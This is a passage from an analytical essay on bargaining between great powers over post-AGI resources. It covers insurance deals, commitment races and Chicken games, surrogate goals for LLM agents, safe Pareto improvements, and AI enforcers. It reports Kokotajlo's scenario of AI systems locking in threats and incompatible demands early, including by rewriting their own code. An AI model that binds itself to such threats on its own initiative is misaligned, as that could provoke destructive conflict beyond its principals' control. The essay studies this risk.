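If utility is linear and conflict destroys nothing, a deal offers no gain. (The gamble comes out half a unit ahead, but only because the 10,000 units that the deal divides leave out the loser's single unit.) If conflict destroys a fifth of the winner's prize, each side again gains about 1,000 units from an even split at even odds. This gain is Fearon's surplus. Unlike the insurance surplus, it stays the same whatever the odds, at 1,999 units for the two sides combined, so two states with linear utility lose nothing by waiting as long as they settle before the conflict starts. They would have a reason to hurry if the race itself were harmful, for example because rushing made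 a catastrophic accident more likely, or if the leader might soon be able to win with little destruction.

Insurance can benefit both states even if only one of them is risk-averse. If the United States valued resources linearly and China logarithmically, then at even odds the United States would demand just over half, and China would accept anything above 100 units. China would in effect give up some of its expected resources so that the United States would take on its risk. Moorhouse makes this point with two individuals, Annie and Bob, who will each have 100 units if the economy does well and 10 if it does badly, with both outcomes equally likely. Annie is indifferent to risk, while Bob has logarithmic utility. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units in the good case, and she agrees to give him 8 in the bad one. Annie's expected holding rises from 55 to 66 units, and the value of Bob's prospects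 to him rises from 31.6 guaranteed units to 35.5.

People can also trade when they care about different outcomes. In another of Moorhouse's examples, Ava thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain moral theory is correct, in which case resources would do a hundred times as much good. She and Ben will each have 50 units of resources either way. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if the theory proves correct, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it does not. Her expected impact rises from 545 to about 1,040, and his expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4. An AI system they both trusted could later judge whether the theory was correct. But Ava can at most roughly double her expected impact, because Ben has only as many units to trade as she already has. Two great powers of similar size would face the same limit.

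#### Are states risk-averse about their share?

Moorhouse assumes that governments are risk-averse, but the evidence is better for individuals. Bostrom and colleagues point out that most people would much rather be sure of power over their own lives than have a 10 per cent chance of power over ten people's lives. A government that mainly wants its citizens to be safe and rich may have similar preferences, since a small fraction of the resources could provide that. But a government with a mission to spread its ideology may not, because twice the resources could spread it twice as far. Moorhouse notes that impartial moral goals may similarly scale more linearly with resources than selfish ones.

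According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Presidents Trump and Biden both believed that the United States must keep its lead in AI or risk a world dominated by communist China. A leader who holds this belief mainly out of fear of domination should find a guaranteed half of the future attractive, but one who sees parity as a step towards domination would reject it.

The value of insurance also depends on how a winner would treat the loser. Under logarithmic utility, the gamble would be worth 316 guaranteed units if the winner left the loser with the 10 units it has today, and 3,162 if the winner left it with 1,000. So a state has less reason to insure if it expects mercy or if, like Patell and Guest, it doubts that anyone will gain a decisive advantage. But even a small risk can matter. If each side had a 5 per cent chance of dominating the other, and they would otherwise end up with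 5,000 units each, a state with logarithmic utility would value its prospects at only about 3,400 units.

### When rivals disagree about the odds

The argument for making a deal as early as possible assumes that both sides agree on p, but they may not. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes a long-standing belief in Washington that the United States had the advantage in its AI race with China. The two governments may also disagree on what would count as winning. In JPMorganChase's analysis, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring an unassailable strategic advantage, while China is betting on wide adoption and building AI into physical systems.

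Two states can still reach a deal when both are somewhat optimistic about winning. If each has logarithmic utility and thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning, each demands only 1,585 units, which leaves plenty to share. An even split stays acceptable until both put their own chances above 0.92. With square-root utility, the limit is 0.70. States with linear utility that expect no losses from conflict cannot agree if they are optimistic at all. Hirshleifer saw that people with different beliefs may prefer to bet against each other because each thinks he knows better, and gave horse racing as an example.

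Disagreement about the odds can also make it better to wait than to sign early. If two states with logarithmic utility each put their own chances at 0.95, each would demand 6,310 units, and together they would want more than there is to divide. If a joint assessment convinced both that the United States had a 0.7 chance, their demands would fall to 631 and 16 units, and they could make a deal. Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, found the same two effects in a model of asset markets. Better information removed some opportunities to insure, but it also brought traders' beliefs closer together, and everyone's prospects could improve when the second effect was larger. Rivals might therefore do best to exchange enough information to agree roughly on the odds, then sign before they learn who will win.

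### Holding the winner to the deal

Insurance of this kind needs an unusually strong promise, because the state that has to keep it is the one that has just won. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall's *Informal Insurance Arrangements in Village Economies* models a very small-scale version of this problem, in which households insure one another but can impose only limited penalties for breaking a promise. Any workable arrangement has to account for the fact that a household will stop paying when it gains more by doing so than it loses. A village can at least shun such a household, but reputation and sanctions do little to restrain a state that can dominate everyone else.

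A winner would be less tempted to break the agreement if it were risk-averse. A state with logarithmic utility that already has 5,000 units would gain only 0.30 in utility by seizing the other 5,000, but would lose 3.70 if the attempt left it with 1. An enforcer with an 8 per cent chance of inflicting that loss would deter it. The chance would have to be 30 per cent for a state with square-root utility and 50 per cent for one with linear utility. The states with the most to gain from insurance would thus be the easiest to hold to the agreement, provided that something could still threaten them after they had won. Moorhouse considers several designs for an enforcer and is unsure whether any would work, but is "more hopeful than not".

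In a LessWrong reply to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Moorhouse's summary of the essay, a reader disputed whether rivals need to sign anything in advance. The reader suggested that some kinds of agent might share their winnings afterward, because they would see that they would have agreed to the deal if anyone had proposed it. A winner might well do this, but the commitment problem remains, because a rival deciding today whether to race would need some way to know that the winner would share.

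### Signing before anyone understands the terms

The main objection, according to Moorhouse, is that people might make enormously consequential decisions before they are wise enough. A party might later see that the deal was a mistake even given the odds at the time, which is different from regretting insurance that was never needed. For example, people might sell their claims to future resources because they cannot imagine wanting more than they have, and later think of many uses for them. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became very rich.

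A state could make a similar mistake in the great-power example. At even odds, a state with logarithmic utility would rather have 200 guaranteed units than take the gamble. Suppose it signed on those terms and later decided, after more thought, that every unit mattered equally. It would have given up a gamble with an expected value of 5,000.5 units for 200. If it had held out for an even split, it would have given up only half a unit in expected value. Splitting in proportion to the odds protects a state against being wrong about its own risk aversion, but not against other mistakes, such as misjudging the odds or handing over something it should never have traded.

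Moorhouse suggests several safeguards. The parties might have to pass a rigorous test of whether they understood the stakes and, ideally, had good judgement. It would be hard to find a broadly accepted standard when people already disagree about how much understanding to require before euthanasia or elective surgery. Courts or other arbiters might also void a deal if one party had seriously misjudged the terms given what it could have known. Existing law allows this only in extreme cases, such as duress, and Moorhouse leaves open who would decide and how they would tell a real mistake from a losing party's regret. The parties could instead agree in advance to let a future AI model void the deal, but the people most likely to make a terrible bargain might not include such a clause. A cap could limit each party's stake to perhaps 10 per cent of their eventual claim on future resources.

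Moorhouse admits that none of these safeguards is watertight and that they could also block good deals. The essay ends up in favour of allowing the most robust kinds of deal gradually. Moorhouse is keenest on power-sharing between great powers, partly because it would leave the world with more than one political system, but also thinks it the hardest kind to bring about. (Countries outside such a deal would have no guaranteed share, though they would do no better if a single winner took everything.)

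Tests and voiding rules suit individuals better than great powers. If the leaders of the United States and China failed a test, nobody could stop the two countries from signing. A voiding rule would be dangerous once one of them had won, because the winner could gain 5,000 units from a ruling that the deal had been a mistake. Whoever made that ruling would need as much protection from the winner as the enforcer does.

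Another reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* replied that the two states should agree not to build superintelligence until there was a broad consensus on how to do so safely. If such an agreement held, it could also keep the likely winner uncertain for longer, giving the states more time to study the terms of a deal before the surplus shrank.

A cap would work better between states than its small size suggests. Suppose the United States and China each committed only 10 per cent of whatever it ended up with. The winner would keep about 9,000 units and the loser would have about 1,000. For a state with logarithmic utility and even odds of winning, that prospect is worth about 3,000 guaranteed units, compared with 100 without a deal and 5,000 with an even split. Even a 1 per cent cap would raise the value to about 1,000. Most of the benefit comes from saving the loser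 from ruin, which takes only a small part of the total, so very risk-averse rivals could insure each other without dividing the whole future in advance. But the loser would have to rely on a promise from a rival nine times its size.

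## Commitments used as threats, and races to commit first

A device that makes promises binding can also make demands binding. In Moorhouse's great-power example, at even odds, both states gain from any split between 1:99 and 99:1. Each therefore has a reason to bind itself to reject anything less than, say, 70 per cent. If the United States did this first, China would have to choose between 30 per cent of the total and a gamble worth 1 per cent to it, and would take the 30 per cent. If both did it, there would be no deal.

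### Winning by giving up options

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The seller knows this and holds out for a high price. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he would refuse to buy. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, the seller has to accept it, and the buyer gains from having made every higher price worse for himself.

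The seller can still get around the bet by offering the third party a small sum to cancel it and threatening to sell for $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party would collect nothing. Schelling suggests betting with so many people that the seller cannot negotiate with them all, or using an institution that depends on its reputation for never renegotiating. An AI system built only to hold the buyer to the bet might work even better, because the seller's money would give it no reason to cancel.

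Schelling saw the same tactic in labor and diplomatic negotiations. Union officials stir up their members before wage talks so management can see that the officials would lose their jobs if they accepted less than the union demanded. American diplomats can hold a firm line when Congress has fixed their position by law and will not meet again in time to change it.

Schelling is interested in threats that commit a person to doing something that would also hurt him, such as ramming a car that does not give way. The driver does not want to ram the other car, even after it refuses to yield. But if the threat works, he never has to carry it out, so making a huge threat may leave him no worse off than making a small one, as long as the other driver believes it.

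These tactics fail when both sides use them at once. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by post, each bound by an offer as soon as they sign it. If each signs a final demand before the other's letter arrives, neither can accept the other's offer.

### A game of demands

A simple game shows how much both sides can lose this way. Two sides must divide 10. Each decides, without knowing what the other is doing, whether to bind itself to accept no less than 7. If neither does, they get 5 each. If only one does, it gets 7 and the other gets 3. If both do, they cannot agree and both get nothing.

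A side that commits gets 7 instead of 5 if the other holds back, but nothing instead of 3 if the other also commits. Game theorists call this Chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. In two of the equilibria, one side commits and the other holds back, but nothing in the game determines which side gets the 7. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each side commits with a probability p that makes the other indifferent between committing and holding back. Committing is worth 7(1 − p) and holding back is worth 3p + 5(1 − p), and these are equal when p is 0.4. There is then a 16 per cent chance that both commit, and each side can expect 4.2 on average, less than the 5 each would have had if neither had been able to commit.

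The damage grows with the size of the demand. If the sides could commit to demanding 9 instead of 7, each would do so 80 per cent of the time. They would clash 64 per cent of the time, and each would get only 1.8 on average.

If one side commits and the other finds out before choosing, they don't clash. The second side accepts its 3, which is unfair to it but wastes nothing.

#### Commitments that sometimes fail

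Commitments do not always hold. A leader who has vowed never to compromise may find that voters do not mind a compromise. Yet unreliable commitments can be more tempting than reliable ones.

Vincent Crawford analysed such commitments formally in 1982. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) simplifies his model. Both sides announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side learns its penalty for backing down, which is either zero or greater than the value of the whole prize. It then decides whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer. Dutta finds that when the probability of the high penalty is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of deadlock.

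Suppose each demand has a 20 per cent chance of sticking, both sides can see which demands have stuck, and B demands 5. A can be sure of 5 by demanding 5. If A demands 7 instead, the demand fails to stick 80 per cent of the time, and A can retreat to 5 without penalty. In the other 20 per cent, A gets 7 if B can still back down and nothing if B cannot, which averages 5.6. Demanding 7 is therefore worth at least 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5.6 = 5.12, and B has the same incentive to demand more.

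In 2008, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a starker conclusion, that both sides try to commit to taking the entire prize. In their model, each attempt has a small cost and succeeds with a fixed probability q, so the two sides clash with probability q². If B's attempt succeeds, A gets nothing whether or not it has committed, but if B's fails, a successful commitment wins A everything. A therefore risks only the small cost of trying. If commitments never fail, there are also outcomes in which one side takes everything and the other does not try to commit. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), the 2008 result applies to commitments that have a small cost, are irreversible, can be made only before talks begin and may fail.

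The table below applies this reasoning to the prize of 10. It ignores the small cost of trying and assumes an even split when neither commitment holds.

| Chance that an attempted commitment holds | Clashes if a side can commit to all 10 | Each side then expects | Clashes if 7 is the most it can commit to | Each side then expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4.8 | 4% | 4.8 |
| 40% | 16% | 4.2 | 16% | 4.2 |
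| 60% | 36% | 3.2 | 16% | 4.2 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.95 | 16% | 4.2 |

If the two sides can commit to any demand, more reliable commitments lead to more clashes. If they can demand no more than 7, the rate of clashes stops rising at 16 per cent, because each side makes fewer attempts to commit as its rival's attempts become more likely to succeed. An AI enforcer that upheld any demand could therefore do more harm as it became more reliable.

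Dutta also shows that the risk can disappear when the cost of backing down can take any value in a range and each side sees the costs almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. A greedier demand gives the opponent less reason to concede, so both sides have a reason to moderate their demands. If both always face the same cost, they never end in disagreement. If their costs are independent, disagreement disappears when high costs are likely enough. The public often sets these costs. Dutta's example is Anna Hazare's campaign for a tougher anti-corruption law in India. Nobody knew beforehand how people would react, but the campaign drew such enormous support that Hazare would have lost a great deal by retreating, and the government backed down.

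An AI system with a fixed instruction never to accept less than 7 looks more like the all-or-nothing case. Human bargainers may also be gentler than theory predicts. In an experiment reported in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlass and Miettinen, 2025), people exploited the power to commit, but less than predicted.

### Perimeter and the problem of secret threats

A government that threatens nuclear retaliation might not carry it out. It might have no reason to, since destroying the attacker's cities would not bring back its own, and the first strike might have killed everyone with the authority to give the order. Automatic retaliation is meant to remove both doubts, so that no attacker can hope to get away with a strike.

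The Soviet Union built a system with this purpose, called Perimeter and known in the West as Dead Hand. It entered service in 1985. In the best-supported accounts, which come from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, and from David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), people make the final decision. Leaders would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the General Staff was lost, the power to retaliate would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country, transmitting firing orders to the surviving missiles. According to Hoffman, the Soviet authorities considered a fully automatic version but did not build it. Other Soviet veterans have given conflicting accounts, and Russia has not published enough to show how automatic the system was or is today.

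The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret from the United States. The American analyst Bruce Blair described it publicly only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. As Schelling stresses, a threat works only if the other side knows about it. Suppose an attacker would gain 4 if its victim does not retaliate and lose 100 if it does. The attacker will strike if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below about 4 per cent. If a secret system raises the real chance from 3 per cent to 90 per cent, the attacker still estimates 3 per cent, so it strikes and both countries are probably destroyed.

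Yarynich described another benefit, which did not depend on the Americans knowing about Perimeter. A Soviet leader who received an unclear warning of attack could wait, because retaliation would still be possible if the warning proved true. As a threat, however, Perimeter could deter only people who knew or suspected that it existed. Publicity also carries a risk, because an enemy who knows how such a system works may find a way to disable it.

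### Racing to commit first

If the first side to commit gets 7 and the other gets 3, being first is worth 4. In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that this advantage could push powerful AI systems to bind themselves too early and with too little thought.

The argument is about agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to a believable threat when resisting would be worse for it. It may resist if giving in would invite more threats later, but Kokotajlo expects that in some cases the stakes will be too high, or reputation too weak, for this to matter. The agent that commits first can then largely dictate what the other does.

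An agent commits first, in the sense that matters here, if it commits before learning of its rival's commitment, even if the rival committed earlier. An agent that studies its rival before committing may discover a commitment that it then has to accommodate, while one that commits without looking avoids this. Schelling noticed that a bargainer who is known to be unreachable has a similar advantage. Agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each does better by committing sooner.

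Such a race can waste more than the clashes it leads to. In a standard model of contests, both sides pay their bids and the higher bidder wins. If the two sides in the demand game bid this way to commit first, they would spend a total of 4 on average, leaving each with 3, which is less than the 4.2 each expects from committing blindly. AI systems might give up time to think in order to commit first, and end up with badly chosen commitments.

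Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to resist bullies and punish them severely. They define bullying by slightly different standards of fairness, and when they meet years later, their commitments force them into all-out war. Such a clash might easily happen, for example if A and B must divide 10 units, of which B can use at most 5. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which means about 6.67 for A and 3.33 for B. If A believes the second division is fair, B believes the first is, and each insists on its share, they demand about 11.67 units between them.

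AI could also make this kind of commitment easier to carry out. In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, suggests that an AI system might deploy subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. This ability would help parties cooperate, but it could also let several of them lock in incompatible demands.

#### Replies to the argument

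One objection is that any AI system clever enough to be dangerous would see the disaster coming. Kokotajlo answers that the pressure to commit starts early, when a system may still be less wise than the people who built it. Another objection is that people rarely make devastating threats or get into damaging fights. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems might do so more often, because they could bind themselves by changing their own code and might be more easily believed and harder to retaliate against. People also do these things more often where no authority can stop them. A third objection is that an AI system persuaded by the argument for committing early would fall for any argument to act before it is too late, and so would be too foolish to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo says only that it would be nice if that were true.

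Another proposed answer is never to give in to threats, so that rivals have no reason to make them. In a discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk agenda, one participant replied that the threatener may have committed earlier, expecting its victim to follow a different policy. A policy of refusal works best if rivals expect it before they make their own commitments. The two sides also have to agree on what counts as a threat, and the AI systems in the bullying example do not.

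Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* gives a reason to think that such races might start later than Kokotajlo fears. Even if early AI systems are better than people at most things, they may struggle to make commitments that others believe, because nobody can reliably read their intentions from their networks. Leskelä suggests that several parties might jointly build a more capable system just to check one another's commitments, which could make treaties possible without anyone having to punish a breach. But Leskelä notes that the ability to commit strengthens threats as well as agreements, so a checking service open to everyone could help start such a race.

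Kokotajlo's argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning and a few anecdotes, and he was not certain that the problem was a big one. The claim about incentives is solid because it follows from the structure of Chicken. It is much less clear how often AI systems would face that structure with no chance to talk first, and how badly they would reason about it.

### Reducing the damage of a clash

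An obvious remedy would be to make a clash less destructive. In the demand game, this can make both sides worse off.

| What each side gets if both commit | How often each side commits | How often they clash | What each side expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 20% | 4% | 4.6 |
| 0 | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| 2 | 67% | 44% | 3.67 |
| 3 | always | always | 3 |
| 5 | always | always | 5 |

Making a clash less harmful makes each side more willing to risk one. Once each side's payoff from a clash reaches 3, committing is never worse than giving way, and both sides always commit. Softening the clash helps only if it leaves each side with a payoff above 4.2. Making a clash more harmful makes each side less willing to risk one, but each has to predict the other correctly. If both wrongly expect the other to back down, both suffer the extra harm.

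#### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is meant to reduce the harm from carrying out threats without changing how anyone bargains. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, a businessman who leaves some decisions to an AI agent. A rival, Alice, says she will spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob therefore gives his agent the surrogate goal of caring as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Her chance of driving Bob out stays the same, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob is unharmed.

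Suppose the adverts would do Bob $1,000 of damage and his agent refuses 30 per cent of such threats. If Alice always carries out her threats, the new goal saves Bob an average of $300 per threat. It costs Alice nothing, because burning money costs her the same as buying adverts.

This depends on Alice believing that the agent cares equally about both threats. An agent that knows the money-burning does no harm may refuse more often, and Alice would then go back to the adverts. Even if the agent treats the two threats alike, she has no reason to switch. To give her one, Bob could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but if Alice failed to notice the new goal, he would have changed his bargaining position without gaining anything.

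Oesterheld and colleagues tested several ways of giving language models a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios that paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly surrogate one. Simply instructing the model worked much less well than fine-tuning it or splitting the task into three steps. In the three-step method, the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat it replaces, and then responds in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals. This method had the fewest side effects on other behaviour. The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, a very old model by 2026 standards. The tests measured whether a model responded the same way to both kinds of threat, not whether it could convince a hostile rival that it would.

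#### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement changes how parties bargain so that each ends up at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however that bargaining would have gone. The parties can therefore accept it without agreeing on who would have won. This is useful in a game of Chicken, where each side may expect the other to swerve, or pretend to expect it.

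*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. If both players dare, they lose 9 each. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1, and if both swerve, they get 3 each. Player 2 also has an option that gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and herself nothing. She would never choose it on her own, but its combined payoff of 8 is higher than that of any other outcome.

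The players agree to choose with tokens before they act. Each secretly writes "dare" or "swerve", they reveal their choices together, and binding commitments turn the result into real actions and payments. For example, if Player 1 writes "dare" and Player 2 writes "swerve", Player 2 takes the 8-point option and Player 1 pays her 3. If both write "dare", they run a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real clash. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 4. Because the payoffs keep their order and relative spacing, each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before.

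The argument assumes that players ignore options that are always worse than another, that they play two games with the same structure in the same way, and that they can make binding joint commitments. It also requires some unused source of value. The demand game has none, because every outcome except a clash shares out the full 10. In those outcomes, neither side can gain unless the other loses, so the payoffs cannot change. The relative spacing between payoffs must also be preserved, so the payoff from a clash stays at zero.

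Sauerberg and Oesterheld offer another scheme that would work here. The two sides play with tokens and sell an outside investor a security that pays 10 if both play the "commit" token. In that case they divide the prize peacefully and hand all of it to the investor, so each side is still left with nothing when both commit. If the investor expects this 16 per cent of the time and pays the full expected value, each side receives half of the 1.6 price, which raises its expected payoff from 4.2 to 5. The investor must be unable to influence the game, and the players must not learn the price before they play.

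After a clash of tokens, though, both sides would rather keep the 10 than pay the investor. An enforcer would have to protect the investor even when the other two parties agreed to cheat. Courts might do this for a house or a contract. But if the prize were most of the world's future resources, probably no outsider would trust two great powers to hand it over.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers programs that bargain for their owners and can read each other's code. In one example, two programs choose a meeting time. Each insists on its owner's favourite slot, so no meeting takes place, although both owners would have preferred a third slot to no meeting. The programs could include a routine that checks for such a clash and looks for an outcome both would accept.

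DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, each owner always does at least as well by allowing enough renegotiation to guarantee each side the least it could get in any efficient outcome. In the demand game, that is 3 each instead of nothing. The result assumes owners are certain that nobody will punish a program for being willing to renegotiate. The guarantee also shrinks if more extreme deals are possible, and would be zero if one side could get the whole 10, leaving the other with nothing.

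A guaranteed minimum does not stop the sides from making greedier demands. If both know that a clash will bring each of them exactly 3, the table shows that they will always clash and get 3 each, less than the 4.2 each expected without renegotiation. So renegotiation makes things safer only if it brings the sides close to a full settlement or if their original demands stay the same.

The parties also have to choose among the available improvements. In simulations, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made improvements possible in many more games but tended to make it harder to agree on one. Adoption is also uncertain. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that AI systems or their overseers might first lock in commitments that rule these remedies out, and it estimates that the equivalent of only about 2.5 people work full-time on the remedies.

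### When commitments lead to a settlement

The outcome depends heavily on how long commitments last. In Miettinen and Perea's own model, the two sides take turns making offers, and any commitment expires at the end of the round. Negotiators whose governments give them new instructions after each failed meeting are in roughly this position. In the model, the sides always reach a deal immediately, and the side that receives the first offer does better than the side that makes it.

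*Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models bargaining in which each side's commitment lasts until it decays at a random time. Both sides commit to incompatible offers, then wait and agree once one commitment has decayed. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the terms are. If an AI enforced a demand that never decayed, the other side would gain nothing by waiting for it to decay.

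Even strong commitments need not cause a clash if bargainers can keep making new demands. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models two sides that each face a penalty for backing down, which grows with the size of the concession. If both refuse to concede, they can try again in the next period. If they know each other well enough to abandon any plan that both could improve on, they agree immediately, even when the penalties are extremely large. What each side gets depends on how patient each side is and how its penalty for conceding compares with its rival's.

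Larger groups can also decide by majority rule. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that when a deal needs everyone's consent, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the gains, but under any majority rule there is none. A holdout has less power when the others can go ahead without it. A coalition of AI companies could use such a rule, but two great powers could not.

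An AI enforcer would therefore be safer if it upheld only terms that both sides had signed. The sides might still use their own AI systems to commit to demands before agreeing on the enforcer's terms, so they would first need to ban one-sided commitments. In the demand game, such a ban raises each side's expected payoff from 4.2 to 5, so two equally placed sides would accept it. But a side confident of committing first would expect 7 without the ban and refuse it, so the ban, like Moorhouse's insurance, is easiest to agree on before either side knows that it is ahead.

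## How AI enforcement compares with other commitment devices

Rivals need something to hold them to an agreement, and people found ways to do this long before AI. Rulers exchanged hostages, often their own children. Builders post bonds they forfeit if they abandon a job. Companies rely on courts, and nuclear powers rely on the threat of retaliation. An AI enforcer is worth its risks only if it can do something these devices cannot.

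A rival deciding whether to rely on a commitment device will want to know who can switch it off and whether outsiders can check how it works. It also matters whether the device can handle unforeseen cases and how much damage it does when it goes off, since it could go off by mistake.

| Device | Who can revoke it | Can a rival check it? | Does it cope with unforeseen cases? | Cost when triggered |
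|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostage or bond | Whoever holds it | Yes | Only if the holder judges fairly | Loss of the hostage or the money |
| Reputation in repeated dealings | Nobody, but it loses force if future dealings stop mattering | Past conduct only | Fairly well | Lost cooperation, often for both sides |
| Delegation to an agent | The principal, by changing the agent's instructions | Only if the instructions are public | As well as the agent does | A failed deal |
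| Outside court | The parties together, or the state behind the court | Mostly | Well, but slowly | Legal fees and damages |
| Automatic retaliation | Its owner | Seldom | Badly | Possibly catastrophic |
| Programs that read one another | Nobody, in theory | Completely, in theory | Only as far as the code allows | Lost cooperation |
| AI enforcer | Depends on the design | Not reliably yet | Potentially well | Anything from a small correction to a war |

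### Hostages, reputations and courts

A hostage or a bond deters cheating in the same way as the penalty in the disarmament example, where anything worth more than 1 is enough. With AI, the gain from cheating could be far larger than any bond. Patell and Guest point out that if AI makes economies grow enormously, sums that look large today may come to seem trivial. In Moorhouse's great-power example, each state has 10 units now and the winner could gain 5,000 by keeping the loser's share, so a state could post everything it owns today and still profit from cheating. It cannot post its future winnings instead, because escrow cannot hold wealth that does not exist yet, as Moorhouse notes in the Forethought essay.

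Someone also has to hold the bond. A rival holding it might invent a breach to keep it, and a neutral holder might be unable to defend it against a state that has just become dominant.

Reputation works well when the same parties expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose the two armed states face the disarmament choice every year, and each disarms until the other cheats, then stays armed permanently. A state that cheats gets a payoff of 4 that year and 1 every year afterwards, instead of 3 every year. Cheating is worthwhile only if a state values next year's payoff at less than a third of this year's. But this assumes that the victim will still be able to punish the cheat next year, and that someone will want to. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States gained by it.

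Past honesty may also be weak evidence of how an agent will act when far more is at stake. Leskelä observes that agents with long-term plans would mostly prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later. As the stakes rise, they can also expect fewer future dealings, because it becomes possible to wipe out a rival.

A court provides a neutral judge who can fill gaps in a contract and refuse to enforce threats. Leskelä notes that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages if nobody pays. However, a court can bind only parties weaker than the state behind it, and no state is strong enough to bind the United States or China. Moorhouse argues that if somebody created a world police force strong enough to bind them, everyone would have an overwhelming reason to try to take control of it.

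### Agents with secret instructions

A bargainer can also commit by handing a decision to someone with different incentives. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, give an example. Player 1 has $6 to divide and can offer Player 2 either $1 or $5. If Player 2 refuses, both get nothing. Player 2 would rather have $1 than nothing, so Player 1 offers $1. Now suppose Player 2 hires an agent to answer the offer, under a public contract that pays the agent only for refusing $1 or accepting $5. Player 1 then has to offer $5 to get anything.

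If the contract is secret, the advantage may disappear. Player 1 cannot see the agent's tough instructions, so the instructions do not change the offer. A tough agent would then only turn down $1 that Player 2 would gladly have taken, so Player 2 has no reason to write such a contract. Katz argued in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) that, under certain conditions, a game has the same equilibria with hidden contracts as it has without agents.

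Real contracts contain terms meant to motivate an agent or share risk, and Katz showed that these terms can credibly commit the agent as a side effect. Koçkesen and Ok found that hiring an agent can also create commitment when Player 1 can see that Player 2 has paid for one but cannot see the contract. Player 1 may reason that nobody would pay an agent just to accept $1, so the instructions are probably tough. This assumes that Player 2 does not secretly rewrite the contract afterwards.

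If a government announced that its AI systems would honour a treaty but kept their training and instructions secret, it would be in much the same position as Player 2 with a hidden contract. Koçkesen and Ok's exception would probably not help it. States have many reasons to build AI systems, so a rival could not infer from the systems' existence that they had instructions to keep a promise. As a deterrent, the secret Soviet retaliation system, Perimeter, had the same weakness.

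### Programs that read one another

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied the opposite extreme, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program in full before choosing a move. A player could, for example, submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise.

Suppose both armed states submit this program. The texts match, so both disarm and each gets 3. If State A submits anything else, the texts differ and B's program keeps B armed, so A gets at most 1. Neither state can gain by submitting a different program, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. The states cooperate even though they play only once and have no court to enforce an agreement.

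The arrangement breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program's code would make the other defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues wrote that a population of such programs would be like a war between incompatible cliques. If two states wrote their programs separately, the programs would almost certainly not match, even if both states wanted to cooperate.

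A program could instead run its opponent's code to predict its move. But if the opponent does the same, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever reaches a decision. Barasz and colleagues avoid this with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as the rules of proof are sound, meaning they never prove anything false, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

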